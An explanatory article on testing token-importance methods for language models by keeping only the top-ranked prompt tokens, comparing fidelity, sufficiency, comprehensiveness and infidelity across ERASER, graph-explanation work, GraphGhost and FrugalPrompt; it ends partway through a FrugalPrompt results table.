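# Testing token-importance rankings by keeping only the top-ranked input tokens: fidelity against sparsity

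## What is tested when only the top-ranked tokens are kept?

A large language model processes the user's text, called the prompt, as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. A token-importance method scores each token of the prompt by its influence on the model's answer. Some methods take the scores from attention weights, the numbers inside the model that set how much each position in the text draws on the others. Others use gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a very small change in the input. Still others delete pieces of the input and record how the output changes. Sorting the tokens by score produces a ranking, which researchers often show as a heat-map of the text, with the high-scoring words in the strongest colour.

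One way to test a token-importance ranking is to keep only the top k percent of a prompt's tokens, run the model on this perturbed prompt, and check whether it gives the same answer as it does for the full prompt. Fidelity is the share of test prompts for which the answers match. Plotting fidelity against k gives a fidelity-sparsity curve, which should stay high even at small k if the ranking is good.

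Suppose a model that labels reviews positive or negative answers "positive" for "I loved the cast and the ending was wonderful." The review has ten tokens, counting each word and the full stop as one. A method scores "wonderful" at 0.45, "loved" at 0.40 and every other token below 0.05. At a retained share of 20 percent, the model receives only "loved wonderful". If it still answers "positive", the item counts as preserved. But with only two labels, the model might well answer "positive" to "the was" too, so the test needs a random baseline, which keeps the same number of tokens but picks them at random.

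### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heat-map is a claim that some words mattered more to the model's decision than others. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat heat-maps as claims that researchers can test. They also separate two qualities that much of the earlier literature had conflated. Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation, and faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects how the model reached its output.

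The ranking in the review example is very plausible, since almost anyone would pick "loved" and "wonderful", but that is hardly any evidence that the model relied on those words. Perhaps the model learned in training that reviews containing "cast" tend to be favourable, and its prediction depended mostly on that word. The heat-map would then be wrong, even though it would look just as sensible.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people, even experts, cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write a set of correct explanations to compare against. Showing that users make better decisions with an explanation doesn't establish faithfulness either. As a counterexample, they imagine a system whose heat-maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random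 punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with the nicer-looking maps and make better decisions, even though no map reflected anything the model had done. As an example of real harm, they describe a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual grounds.

Their guidelines also rule out using correct labels provided by humans, because a good method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Fidelity meets this condition because it compares the answer to the perturbed prompt with the model's own answer to the full prompt, whether or not that answer is correct.

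The token scores that agree best with human judgement are not always those that best identify the tokens a classifier relies on. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) released *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages, called rationales, that support each label. For one classifier of film reviews, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.97, they compared token scores from attention, gradients and LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the input. Attention agreed best with the human marks, at 0.417 on a scale that rewards high scores for marked tokens, followed by gradients at 0.385 and LIME at 0.280. The order reversed when the researchers removed the top-ranked tokens and measured the classifier's loss of confidence. The average fall was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients and 0.129 for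 attention.

### Keeping the selection and removing it

Removing the top tokens is one of two tests in ERASER, and the other is to keep them and remove everything else. Write x for the full input, r for the selected tokens and x∖r for the input without them. Let p( ) be the probability that the model gives, on each of these inputs, to the answer it chose on the full one. Then:

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

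comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖r)

The name "sufficiency" is misleading, because a low score is the good result. It means that the selected tokens alone support the answer almost as well as the whole text does. For comprehensiveness, a high score is good, because removing the selected tokens should make the model less confident in its answer. Either score can be negative, which happens when the model is more confident on the reduced text than on the whole text.

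Keeping only the top-ranked tokens of a prompt is the sufficiency test, but fidelity measures only whether the model's answer changes, not how much its probability falls. If the probability of the original answer falls from 0.95 to 0.55 in a two-label task, the sufficiency loss is 0.40, while the fidelity score is unaffected because the answer is the same.

The two tests can disagree, and two cues are enough to make them do so. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

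| Review | Selection | p(x) | p(r) | p(x∖r) | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I loved the cast and the ending was wonderful. | wonderful | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| I loved the cast and the ending was wonderful. | loved, wonderful | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| The ending was not bad. | not | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

In the first row, either cue is enough by itself to produce the answer, so "wonderful" alone passes the sufficiency test perfectly. It fails the comprehensiveness test completely, because "loved" is still enough after "wonderful" is removed. Selecting both words passes both tests. In the last row, the cues work only together. Removing "not" turns the review negative, so the word clearly mattered, but "not" by itself gives the model very little information.

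A single score per token cannot represent either arrangement. Jacovi and Goldberg note that tests of heat-maps assume that different parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption they do not endorse.

A result similar to the last row appears in real data, on the e-SNLI dataset in ERASER. Each input is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Removing attention's top tokens hurt the classifier a little more than removing random ones (0.105 against 0.081), but keeping only attention's top tokens was worse than keeping random ones (a sufficiency of 0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better). Every method has poor sufficiency scores on this dataset, which may be partly because the inputs average 16 tokens, so the top 5 percent is less than one token.

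DeYoung and colleagues used two rules to decide how many tokens to select. The first takes as many top-ranked tokens as people marked on average in that dataset. The second, used for the figures above, takes the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent in turn and averages the results, so that the outcome doesn't depend on a single cut-off. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on random scores, averaged over ten runs.

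Both scores depend on how the model behaves on incomplete text as well as on the ranking, and that behavior can change while the model's ordinary performance stays the same. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), an added procedure raised the comprehensiveness of random rankings from 0.05 to 0.65 on a dataset of medical trial reports. The rankings were still uninformative, and the classifier's F1 score stayed at 58.2.

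### Where the fidelity-sparsity curve comes from

The habit of disturbing an input in order of importance came to text from images. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, replaced small squares of a picture with random pixel values, starting with the square that a heat-map ranked highest, and tracked the classifier's score f after each step. With x₀ for the intact image and xₖ for the image after k replacements, their summary measure is

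AOPC = average over images of [ 1/(L+1) · Σₖ₌₀ᴸ ( f(x₀) − f(xₖ) ) ]

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and a larger area means that the score fell sooner. The test stopped at 100 squares, about 16 percent of the image, because its purpose was to evaluate the top of the ranking, not how a method sorts the background. The experiment also included a baseline that ran the squares in random order. On one of the three image collections, the gradient-based heat-maps did worse than this baseline.

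Testing a selection by keeping only the chosen words, rather than by removing them, has a separate source in work on text. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, required a rationale to be short and to suffice for nearly the same prediction as the whole text. They trained two networks together, one to select words and one to predict from only those words. The training loss combined the squared prediction error with a penalty for each word selected and a penalty for each break between selected and unselected stretches. By varying the penalties, they got systems that kept different amounts of text, and they plotted prediction error on beer reviews against the percentage of words kept. This plot is a precursor of the fidelity-sparsity curve. With few words kept, the error was already close to that of the best network reading full reviews. In a second task,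 finding similar questions on a help forum, selecting about 12 percent of the words gave slightly better results than using the full question bodies (54.6 against 53.0 in mean average precision, a measure of how high the right matches rank).

Lei and colleagues' test differs from the test on prompts in two ways. They measured error against reviewers' ratings, not against the prediction from the full text. Their predictor was also trained on fragments throughout, whereas a token-importance test gives fragments to an existing model.

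The terms "fidelity" and "sparsity" come from research on graph neural networks, which take in networks of nodes and links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2018) defined fidelity as the loss of accuracy after blanking out every atom with an importance above 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. They defined sparsity as one minus the share of atoms that the explanation picked out. On a toxicity dataset, a gradient method had a fidelity of 0.53, while no other method exceeded 0.19. But its sparsity was about 0.2 percent, which means that it had marked nearly every atom as important. Blanking out nearly the whole molecule will damage most predictions even if the ranking is poor, so fidelity needs to be read together with sparsity.

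The remedy is to hold the amount constant. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, advised researchers to select a fixed percentage of the input for every method and then compare, and they drew fidelity curves across a range of sparsity levels. They also split the measure in two. Fidelity+ is the loss when the selection goes, and Fidelity− is the loss when only the selection stays. These are comprehensiveness and sufficiency under other names, and *FlowX* (2022), a later method for explaining graph networks, indeed interprets Fidelity− as a measure of sufficiency. In its accuracy form,

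Fidelity− = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) − 1(ŷᵢ′ = yᵢ) ]

where N is the number of graphs, ŷᵢ is the prediction on the full graph i, ŷᵢ′ the prediction on the selection alone, and 1( ) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Yuan and colleagues take yᵢ to be the model's own original prediction, so the first term is always 1. The score then reduces to the share of items whose prediction changes. Subtract it from 1 and the result is fidelity in the sense that applies to prompts.

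One of their experiments resembles the test on prompts. They turned sentences from a sentiment dataset into graphs, with a node for each word, and compared methods at a sparsity of 0.7, which in this literature means that 30 percent of the input remains. Keeping a random 30 percent lowered the probability of the original prediction by 0.27 on average. Keeping the 30 percent chosen by GNNExplainer, a widely used method, lowered it by 0.20, which is only modestly better than chance. With SubgraphX, which searches for connected groups of nodes, the probability rose by 0.03.

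Vafa, Deng and colleagues (2021) applied the sufficiency criterion to language models in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* by looking for the smallest set of input tokens that would predict the same output as the full sequence. In *GraphGhost* (2025), Dai, Long and colleagues applied the graph measures of fidelity, infidelity and sparsity to tokens they had traced through language models' internal computations.

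## How is the test run, step by step?

The test requires a model, a set of prompts, a token-importance method and a list of retained shares, such as 10, 20, 30 and 50 percent. The tester first runs the model on each full prompt and stores its answer. The rest of the procedure is as follows:

1. Give each of the prompt's n tokens a score.
2. Rank the tokens from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Keep the top p = ⌈k·n/100⌉ tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number, and drop the rest.
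4. Put the kept tokens back in their original order.
5. Run the model on this perturbed prompt.
6. Record 1 if the new answer matches the stored one and 0 if it doesn't.
7. Average the ones and zeros over all prompts to get the fidelity at k.
8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 for every k on the list, and plot the results as a curve.

For the random baseline, a random draw of p tokens replaces the top p, and everything else stays the same.

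*FRUGALPROMPT* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the first four steps as part of a method for shortening prompts to make them cheaper to run. It sets the temperature to 0, so the model always chooses its most probable next token. At higher temperatures, a model can give two different answers to the same full prompt, so fidelity could fall below 1 even at k = 100.

Their scores come from a small separate model with 110 million parameters, not from the models that answer the prompts, such as Llama-3 and o3-mini. That is fine if the aim is to save money, but a test of faithfulness needs scores meant to describe the model that runs in step 5. If another model's scores do well, this shows that the chosen words carry much of the content, but it is little evidence of whether the scores explain either model.

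Rounding can noticeably change the share of tokens kept. Raiyan and colleagues use the sentence "The movie was good, and I liked it very much", which has 11 tokens, with a retained share of 40 percent. Their formula rounds 4.4 up to 5 tokens, or 45 percent of the sentence, but their example keeps only four ("movie good liked much"), or 36 percent. Rounding up prevents an empty prompt.

Without step 4, the model would receive the words in order of score, so a changed answer might be due to the scrambled order rather than the missing words. Raiyan and colleagues keep the original order for their random selections too.

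*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks: An Experimental Survey* (2022) cautions that the same sparsity can affect different data points differently, so it is unfair to compare fidelity between them. Comparing methods on a single item is sound, because every method keeps the same number of tokens from the same text.

### GraphGhost's definitions

Dai and colleagues posted GraphGhost in October 2025 and revised it in January 2026. For a question with the full set of tokens T, of which the set C contributes to the answer, they define

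sparsity = |C| / |T|

fidelity = 1 if the model's answers to C and to T are the same, and 0 otherwise

where |C| and |T| are the numbers of tokens in each set. Averaging the second quantity over questions gives the fidelity of step 7.

Deciding whether two answers are the same is harder than it sounds, because the models write out their reasoning before they reach a result. Two outputs can both arrive at 57 and share hardly a sentence. Dai and colleagues therefore give both outputs to another language model, gemini-2.5-flash-lite, and ask "Do they have the same final results?", so any mistakes by this judge go straight into the fidelity score. (The prompt as printed in the paper has the full-question output in both slots. This is presumably a typing error, since the judge would otherwise be comparing each answer with itself.)

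GraphGhost follows the eight steps except that it selects tokens by tracing backwards from the answer, through the model's computations, to the tokens that contributed to it. The number of tokens selected depends on thresholds that control how much of the traced graph to keep, so the tester measures sparsity afterwards. For their attention-based comparison, Dai and colleagues instead set the sparsity by ranking the tokens and keeping the top k percent.

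To compare the ranking with random masking fairly, the tester has to keep the same number of tokens in both. *Graph for LLM (2)*, a tutorial by GraphGhost's developer, DDigimon, compares three outputs for each question: the original answer, the answer from the contributing tokens alone, and the answer after random masking at the same sparsity. Matching the number of tokens on each question is safer than matching only the average, because otherwise one method could keep more tokens on the hard questions and the other on the easy ones.

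### Sparsity and infidelity in other papers

GraphGhost defines sparsity as the share of tokens kept, but the graph-explanation papers in the previous section define it as the share of input left out, so their axes run in the opposite direction. Replacing each sparsity s from a graph paper with 1 − s puts both curves on the same axis.

Papers may also differ in what they plot on the vertical axis. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021), which introduced SubgraphX, uses plain "fidelity" to mean Fidelity+, not the keep-only measure Fidelity−. *GStarX* (2022) calls the keep-only loss "inverse fidelity" and plots 1 minus its value, so that higher is better.

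*BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark of graph explanations, uses the word sparsity in yet another sense. It scales the importance weights to sum to 1 and takes their entropy,

H(p) = − Σ p(φ) · log p(φ)

with the sum running over all the features. Entropy is low when a few features hold most of the weight. If a method spread its weight equally over 6 words of a 20-word question, the entropy would be log 6, or about 1.79, against a maximum of log 20, or about 3.00. GraphGhost would give this selection a sparsity of 0.30, and the SubgraphX paper would give it 0.70.

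"Infidelity" causes a similar confusion, since it sounds like 1 minus fidelity. In GraphGhost it is exactly that. Dai and colleagues use it for a different experiment, in which they leave the question whole, switch off parts of the model and count how often the answer changes. But the better-known infidelity comes from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, and is a different quantity. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) prints the formula in full. With f for the model's numerical output, it is

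INFD = E [ ( φᵀI − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )² ]

Here φ is the list of importance scores, I is a random change to the input x, and E is the average over many such changes. φᵀI is the change in output predicted from the scores, and the square brackets hold the actual change. Infidelity is the average squared error of the prediction, so lower is better. For text, the prediction is often just the sum of the altered tokens' scores, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) explains.

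The film review from the previous section shows the difference. Removing "wonderful" (score 0.45) or "loved" (0.40) alone left the probability of "positive" at 0.95, but removing both lowered it to 0.50. The table gives the infidelity over these three removals.

| Removed | Predicted fall | Actual fall | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| loved | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
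| loved, wonderful | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.16 |

The average is about 0.17. Doubling every score doesn't change the ranking, so the kept tokens and the fidelity stay the same, but infidelity rises to about 1.00. Fidelity depends only on the order of the scores, whereas infidelity also depends on their size, so a method can do well on one and badly on the other. Shilpika and colleagues add that the absolute size of infidelity depends on the scale of f and the strength of the changes, so it is most useful for comparing methods under the same set-up.

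### A worked example

GraphGhost includes a school arithmetic question that makes the steps easy to follow by hand. With simplified numbers, it reads: "Alyssa picked 25 limes and Mike picked 32 limes. Tom picked 12 plums. How many limes were picked in all?" The scores and model answers below are invented for illustration.

If we count whole words and ignore punctuation, the question has 20 words, so keeping 30 percent leaves 6. Suppose a method ranks "32" highest, followed by "25", "many", the "limes" after 25, "How" and the "limes" after 32. "Limes" occurs three times in the question, and each occurrence has its own score. Restoring the original order gives "25 limes 32 limes How many". The model answers 57 to this fragment, as it did to the full question, so the item scores 1.

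A random draw of six words might give "Alyssa and picked 12 many in". The only number left is 12, the number of plums. The model answers 12, and the item scores 0.

Computing the sum requires both 25 and 32. If the random baseline keeps 6 of the 20 words, the chance that it keeps both numbers is (6/20) · (5/19), or about 8 percent. The chance rises to 24 percent when it keeps half the words and to 63 percent when it keeps 80 percent of them. It would be lower for a question that needed four particular numbers. One random draw per question is therefore a poor baseline, and averaging over several draws is better.

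Five items are enough to show how the averages work.

| Item | Correct answer | Full prompt | Top 30% | Random 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limes | 57 | 57 | 57 | 12 |
| Trays | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Crayons | 17 | 19 | 17 | 4 |
| Tickets | 40 | 45 | 45 | 9 |
| Buses | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Keeping only the top-ranked words preserves the model's answer on three of the five items (limes, trays and tickets), for a fidelity of 0.6. Keeping random words preserves it only on buses, for a fidelity of 0.2. These scores give one point on each method's curve, at k = 30. Repeating the test at other values of k would give the remaining points.

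In this test of faithfulness, the crayons item rightly counts as a failure for the top-ranked words, even though shortening the prompt corrected the model's mistake. The tickets item rightly counts as a success because the model makes the same mistake with both prompts.

### Choices that papers often leave unstated

The arithmetic so far applies to a prompt that contains only a question. Real prompts also contain instructions, often a chat template (markers that separate the user's text from the model's reply), and sometimes a list of possible answers. The tester has to decide which of these parts the method may drop.

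Dai and colleagues add "Let's think step by step" to their questions. If this instruction is always kept, then at a retained share of 30 percent the model receives 6 words of the limes question and the 5 words of the instruction, or 11 of the 25 words (44 percent). If the instruction is ranked along with the question, the model receives 8 of the 25 words, which may include "think" or "step". A paper could report either selection as "30 percent". GraphGhost defines sparsity over the tokens in the question, which suggests that the instruction is always kept.

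Exempting the chat template usually makes sense, because without its markers a model may continue the user's text instead of answering it. That change in output would have nothing to do with the ranking.

Answer options are a harder case. One GraphGhost example is a question about which two body systems would most directly remove extra fluid from a person's lungs, with four pairs of systems as options. The question has 14 words, and the options have 16, including their letters. If the options are exempt from removal, keeping 30 percent of the question means keeping 5 words, so the model receives 21 of the 30 words and may be able to pick a plausible option with very little of the question. If the options are not exempt, the correct one may be removed, and the model then cannot choose it however well the method ranked the question's words. It seems best to exempt the options and also report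 how often the model gives the same answer from the options alone.

Another choice is whether to rank tokens or whole words. The models in Shilpika and colleagues' experiments split "Passage" into two pieces but kept "Question" whole, and the split word received lower scores. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the piece "age" had a negative score. A token-level selection could therefore keep the first piece of "Passage" and drop the second.

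Splitting is a more serious problem for arithmetic. GraphGhost traces the digit "1" in an answer of 14 as a separate token. If a method drops only the "2" of 32, the input becomes "25 limes 3 limes How many", a different problem whose answer is 28. Ranking whole words avoids this but requires a rule for combining the scores of the pieces. Adding the scores favours words that split into many pieces, and taking the highest favours words with one unusually high-scoring piece. Either rule is defensible as long as the random baseline also draws whole words.

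When a model reasons before answering, it is less clear which tokens count as input, because the model predicts each new token from the text it has already generated as well as from the question. DDigimon gives the example of 1 + 2 + 3. If the model first works out that 2 + 3 = 5, the 5 contributes to the final answer even though it doesn't appear in the question. GraphGhost's traced tokens include such intermediate results as well as words from the question.

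For the fidelity test, DDigimon keeps only the contributing tokens that come from the question. Otherwise, the selection could include the "57" that the model wrote at the end of its working, and copying that number would be enough to preserve the answer. But this restriction also means that the test evaluates only part of the tracing method's output, because the links between intermediate steps never enter the perturbed prompt.

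### Same answer, correct answer or retained probability

Step 6 checks whether the model gives the same answer as before. Raiyan and colleagues instead check whether the answer is correct, because someone who pays for shorter prompts wants them to work. In the five invented items, the model gets three right with the full prompt and three right with the top 30 percent of tokens, so accuracy stays at 0.6. But two of the five answers changed, one from correct to wrong and the other from wrong to correct.

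Many changed answers can cancel out in real results as well. Raiyan and colleagues report that Llama-3 8B classifies film reviews with an accuracy of 0.949 on full reviews and 0.942 on the top 80 percent of tokens as ranked by GlobEnc, one of their two scoring methods. With two labels, between 0.7 and 10.9 percent of the answers could have changed. The change is 0.7 percent if the model repeats all of its earlier mistakes and adds a few, and 10.9 percent if it corrects all of them and makes new ones elsewhere. From the accuracies alone, fidelity could therefore be anywhere from 0.891 to 0.993.

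The two measures give the same result when every full-prompt answer is correct, as in GraphGhost's comparison, which uses 100 samples that all three tested models can solve. This makes the results easy to interpret, but it excludes cases where a model answers the full prompt incorrectly.

A third option is to measure how probable the original answer remains. For a classifier this is the sufficiency score of the previous section. For generated text, Shilpika and colleagues fix the model's original response y, keep only the top-ranked tokens of the prompt, and measure how far the log-probability of y falls. They make the model go through the original response token by token, whatever it would have written by itself, and record the probability it gives to each token. The log-probability of the response is the sum

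log P(y | x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Like sufficiency, this measure registers a loss of confidence even when the answer stays the same, and it needs no judge. However, it requires the model's probabilities. Shilpika and colleagues note that these are easy to get for a model run locally but not for one behind a chatbot or a vendor's interface. They also found that log-probabilities can shift slightly between repeated runs on graphics processors even when the generated text is identical.

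The bigger difficulty is that the probability of a long response depends on its wording as well as its result. In GraphGhost's example, the model starts its solution to the limes question by naming Alyssa and Mike, but the fragment "25 limes 32 limes How many" contains neither name. If the probability of writing "Alyssa" fell from 0.5 to 0.0005, that token alone would lower the response's log-probability by 6.9, even if the model would still answer 57 when generating its own response. The selection would then score poorly because it omits a name that doesn't affect the sum.

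For short answers such as a sentiment label or an option letter, retained probability is the more informative measure and is easy to report alongside fidelity. For answers that include written reasoning, comparing the final results is closer to the purpose of the test. Accuracy is worth reporting in both cases, but it cannot replace a comparison with the model's original answer.

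## How do traced, attention-based and random selections compare?

GraphGhost (Dai et al.) and FrugalPrompt (Raiyan et al.) both ran language models on selected tokens and on random ones, but their results for attention differ. In GraphGhost, choosing tokens by attention preserved the answers to arithmetic problems about as often as choosing them at random. In FrugalPrompt, scores derived from attention did far better than random selection on the same kind of problem. The two studies compute their scores in very different ways.

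### How GraphGhost traces an answer back to the question

In each layer of a language model, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and then a feed-forward block transforms each vector separately. Individual units in the feed-forward blocks tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to follow a signal through them.

GraphGhost gets around this with transcoders. A transcoder is a network that learns to reproduce the output of one feed-forward block from the same input, while keeping most of its own units at zero. Because few units are active, a program can work out which ones passed a signal on.

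Dai and colleagues train one transcoder per layer, with a new set for each combination of model and dataset. They train each set on 5 to 20 million tokens of the model's own answers to the dataset's questions. The training loss is the squared error between the transcoder's output and the block's output, plus a penalty on the total activity of the transcoder's units. DDigimon recommends making the transcoder about three times as wide as the model's vectors.

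The trace for a single question then goes like this:

1. The model writes out its solution, and tracing starts from the final answer token.
2. A program builds a graph of what led the model to produce this token. Each node is a token at a particular layer. Each link has a weight that estimates, from derivatives, how much one node contributed to another.
3. The program ranks the nodes and links by their contribution and discards the weaker ones.
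4. The tokens that still appear in the graph are the contributing tokens.
5. If a contributing token comes from the model's own written solution, the program traces it in the same way. If it comes from the question, tracing stops there.
6. When no generated tokens remain to trace, the contributing tokens from the question form the selection.

Suppose the model writes "25 + 32 = 57" when solving the limes question. Tracing 57 might lead to the 25 and the 32 in the written solution, and tracing those would lead to the same numbers in the question, but not to the 12 plums.

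Dai and colleagues show a real trace from Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that answered 14 to another problem. Some numbers in its solution were copied from the question (30 and 28), and others continued the numbering of the steps. The "1" of 14 got its activation from a nearby equals sign. So a trace can contain tokens that relate more to layout than to arithmetic. When they merge the traces of many questions, the tokens with the most incoming links include spaces, full stops and "the". Few people would highlight these in a heat-map, so a traced selection could be faithful without being plausible.

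The trace also depends on how well the transcoders imitate the blocks they replace. Dai and colleagues accept transcoders whose mean squared error in the first layer has fallen to 0.001, but they give no error for the later layers. Their code's README still lists the evaluation of transcoder training as a to-do item. They also warn that the tracing can miss real links and add spurious ones. The fidelity test partially checks for this, because it runs the original model, without transcoders, on the perturbed prompt. If the trace followed signals that don't exist in the model, the selected tokens would be less likely to preserve the model's answer.

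### The attention baseline

To select tokens by attention, Dai and colleagues score each question token i by the attention it receives from the answer:

Sᵢ = Σⱼ (1/H) · Σₕ aₕ(j, i)

Here j runs over the answer tokens, H is the number of attention heads in the model's last layer, and aₕ(j, i) is head h's attention weight on token i at answer token j. The formula averages these weights over the heads, then sums the averages over the answer tokens.

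Suppose the answer has two tokens and the last layer has two heads. At the first answer token, the heads give the input token "32" attention weights of 0.05 and 0.15, which average 0.10. At the second, they give it 0.20 and 0.30, which average 0.25. The score of "32" is the sum of these averages, 0.35.

These scores take much less computation than a trace, since the model computes its attention weights anyway. But the formula counts only direct attention in one layer, whereas GraphGhost follows chains of links through all the layers. Dai and colleagues write that they adapted GraphGhost's pipeline for the baselines, but the formula doesn't repeat the tracing from one token to the next. If GraphGhost does better, the reason could be the transcoders, the use of every layer or the repeated tracing. Running the same backward trace on attention weights would help separate these explanations.

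### What GraphGhost found

The comparison covers three small models: Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and DS-Qwen-1.5B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on data from a DeepSeek model. The questions come from three datasets: MAWPS (short arithmetic word problems), GSM8K (multi-step school mathematics problems) and ARC (multiple-choice science questions). Dai and colleagues also trace two 8-billion-parameter models and use logical reasoning datasets, but not in this comparison.

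GraphGhost's fidelity curve lies above those of attention-based and random selection throughout. Its lead is largest on MAWPS and GSM8K, where it keeps fidelity high with few tokens. Attention-based selection does about as well as random selection on those two datasets. On ARC with Qwen3, GraphGhost is the only method to exceed a fidelity of 0.5.

A fidelity above 0.5 is modest in absolute terms, since it means only that more than half of the answers stay the same. With four options, guessing would match the earlier answer about a quarter of the time. Any method that keeps every token should reach a fidelity of 1, so random selection would have to pass 0.5 eventually. Since it doesn't do so in the plot, the plotted range must stop well short of the full question.

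Dai and colleagues conclude that attention mostly captures surface correlations, while GraphGhost traces the longer chains of dependence that complex reasoning requires. The curves are consistent with this, but the arithmetic results have a simpler explanation. A solution usually repeats the numbers it needs, so tracing backwards from the answer is a good way to find those numbers in the question. A rule that kept every number and the final sentence might do nearly as well on MAWPS without tracing. Including that rule as a baseline would show how much tracing improves on it.

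The infidelity experiment merged the traces of many questions into one graph and ranked its nodes with PageRank, which gives a node a high score when other high-scoring nodes link to it. The experiment then muted one node at a time, by setting the node's values to zero, and counted how often the answer changed.

| Model | Answers changed, nodes ranked 1–10 | Answers changed, nodes ranked 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
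| Qwen3-0.6B | 58% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 34% |
| Llama-8B | 28% | 25% |

The higher-ranked nodes matter more, although the difference nearly disappears in the largest model. But the table compares two bands of the same ranking and includes no random nodes. In Qwen3-0.6B, the most damaging node was the space token in the last layer. Muting it changed 97 percent of the answers, but this may be because the model could no longer write properly, in which case the result would not show which words of a question the model had used. The muting results therefore only weakly support the token selections.

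### What remains unclear in GraphGhost

A fidelity-sparsity curve needs selections of several sizes, and it is not obvious how GraphGhost produces them. The links have weights while the program traces a single token, but the finished graph for a question is unweighted, so it doesn't rank its tokens. The October 2025 version of the paper merged all questions into one graph and added 1 to a link's weight each time the link recurred. In the revision, Dai and colleagues keep these counts for the merged graph only.

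The most likely explanation is that they varied the thresholds in step 3. According to DDigimon, these set how much of the graph to keep, so lowering them gradually would make tokens drop out one after another, and the order would give a rough ranking. But the paper's table of settings lists only one pair of thresholds for each model, such as 0.5 for nodes and 0.4 for links for the Qwen models.

It is also unclear whether the perturbed prompt ever includes tokens from the model's written solution, which could contain the answer. DDigimon's tutorial excludes these tokens, but the paper's definition of fidelity does not, and the paper's example trace counts generated tokens among the contributing ones. The tutorial is the best evidence that the curves exclude solution tokens, but it appeared in November 2025, two months before the revised paper.

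The number of questions behind each curve is also uncertain. The 100 samples that all three models could solve may be 100 from each dataset or 100 in total. A trace takes between half an hour and three hours, so 100 questions from each dataset would require 900 traces across the three models and 450 to 2,700 hours of computing. The paper describes its experiments as running on a single processor. If there were 100 questions in total, each dataset would contribute about 33, and one changed answer would move a curve by 0.03.

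Dai and colleagues present the comparison only as curves, without a table of values or confidence intervals. GraphGhost's lead over random selection is plausible and consistent across the settings tested, but its size is hard to assess without these. The README for their code lists notebooks for tracing solutions, analysing datasets and perturbing models, and links to example graphs. It doesn't list the attention baseline or a script for the curves, so anyone repeating the comparison would probably have to reconstruct that part from the paper.

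### How FrugalPrompt scores tokens

Raiyan and colleagues published FrugalPrompt in October 2025 and have revised it since. They tested Llama-3 8B, Llama-3 70B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. The tasks were labelling film reviews (IMDb), summarizing news articles, answering commonsense questions about short passages (CosmosQA) and solving mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each model did each task with the full text and with only the top-ranked 80, 60 and 50 percent of the text's tokens.

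The token scores come from BERT, an older kind of language model that processes a whole text at once and produces a vector for each token instead of generating a reply. Raiyan and colleagues compare two ways of extracting these scores, GlobEnc and DecompX.

GlobEnc starts from attention weights, but a token can receive a high weight and still contribute almost nothing if the vector it passes on is close to zero. GlobEnc therefore multiplies each vector by its weight and measures the length of the result. It also accounts for the residual connection, which carries each token's own content forward, and for the rescaling of vectors in each layer. This produces a table for each layer showing how much every token influenced every other. GlobEnc then multiplies these tables together, a step known as attention rollout, to include indirect influence. If token A influences B by 0.5 in one layer and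 B influences C by 0.4 in the next, this path adds 0.2 to A's influence on C.

DecompX keeps the vectors themselves rather than only their lengths. It splits the vector at each position into a sum of parts, one for every input token, and carries the parts separately through all the layers. This includes the feed-forward blocks, which GlobEnc only approximates through the residual connection. Because these blocks are not linear, DecompX uses a linear approximation to divide their output among the parts. At the end, the encoder's score for a class c is the sum of the tokens' contributions:

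y_c = Σₖ y_c←k

where y_c←k is the contribution of token k. A contribution can be negative, which means that the token counts against the class. GlobEnc measures only how much influence a token has, not which answer it favours.

### Top, random and bottom tokens in FrugalPrompt

Raiyan and colleagues also tried random tokens and the lowest-ranked tokens, using one of the best-performing models for each task. The table gives the share of correct answers. With the full text, o3-mini scored 0.961 on GSM8K and 0.957 on IMDb, and Gemini scored 0.880 on CosmosQA.

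| Dataset and model | Kept | GlobEnc top | GlobEnc bottom | DecompX top | DecompX bottom | Random (two results) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, o3-mini | 80% | 0.724 | 0.040 | 0.850 | 0.045 | 0.373, 0.381 |
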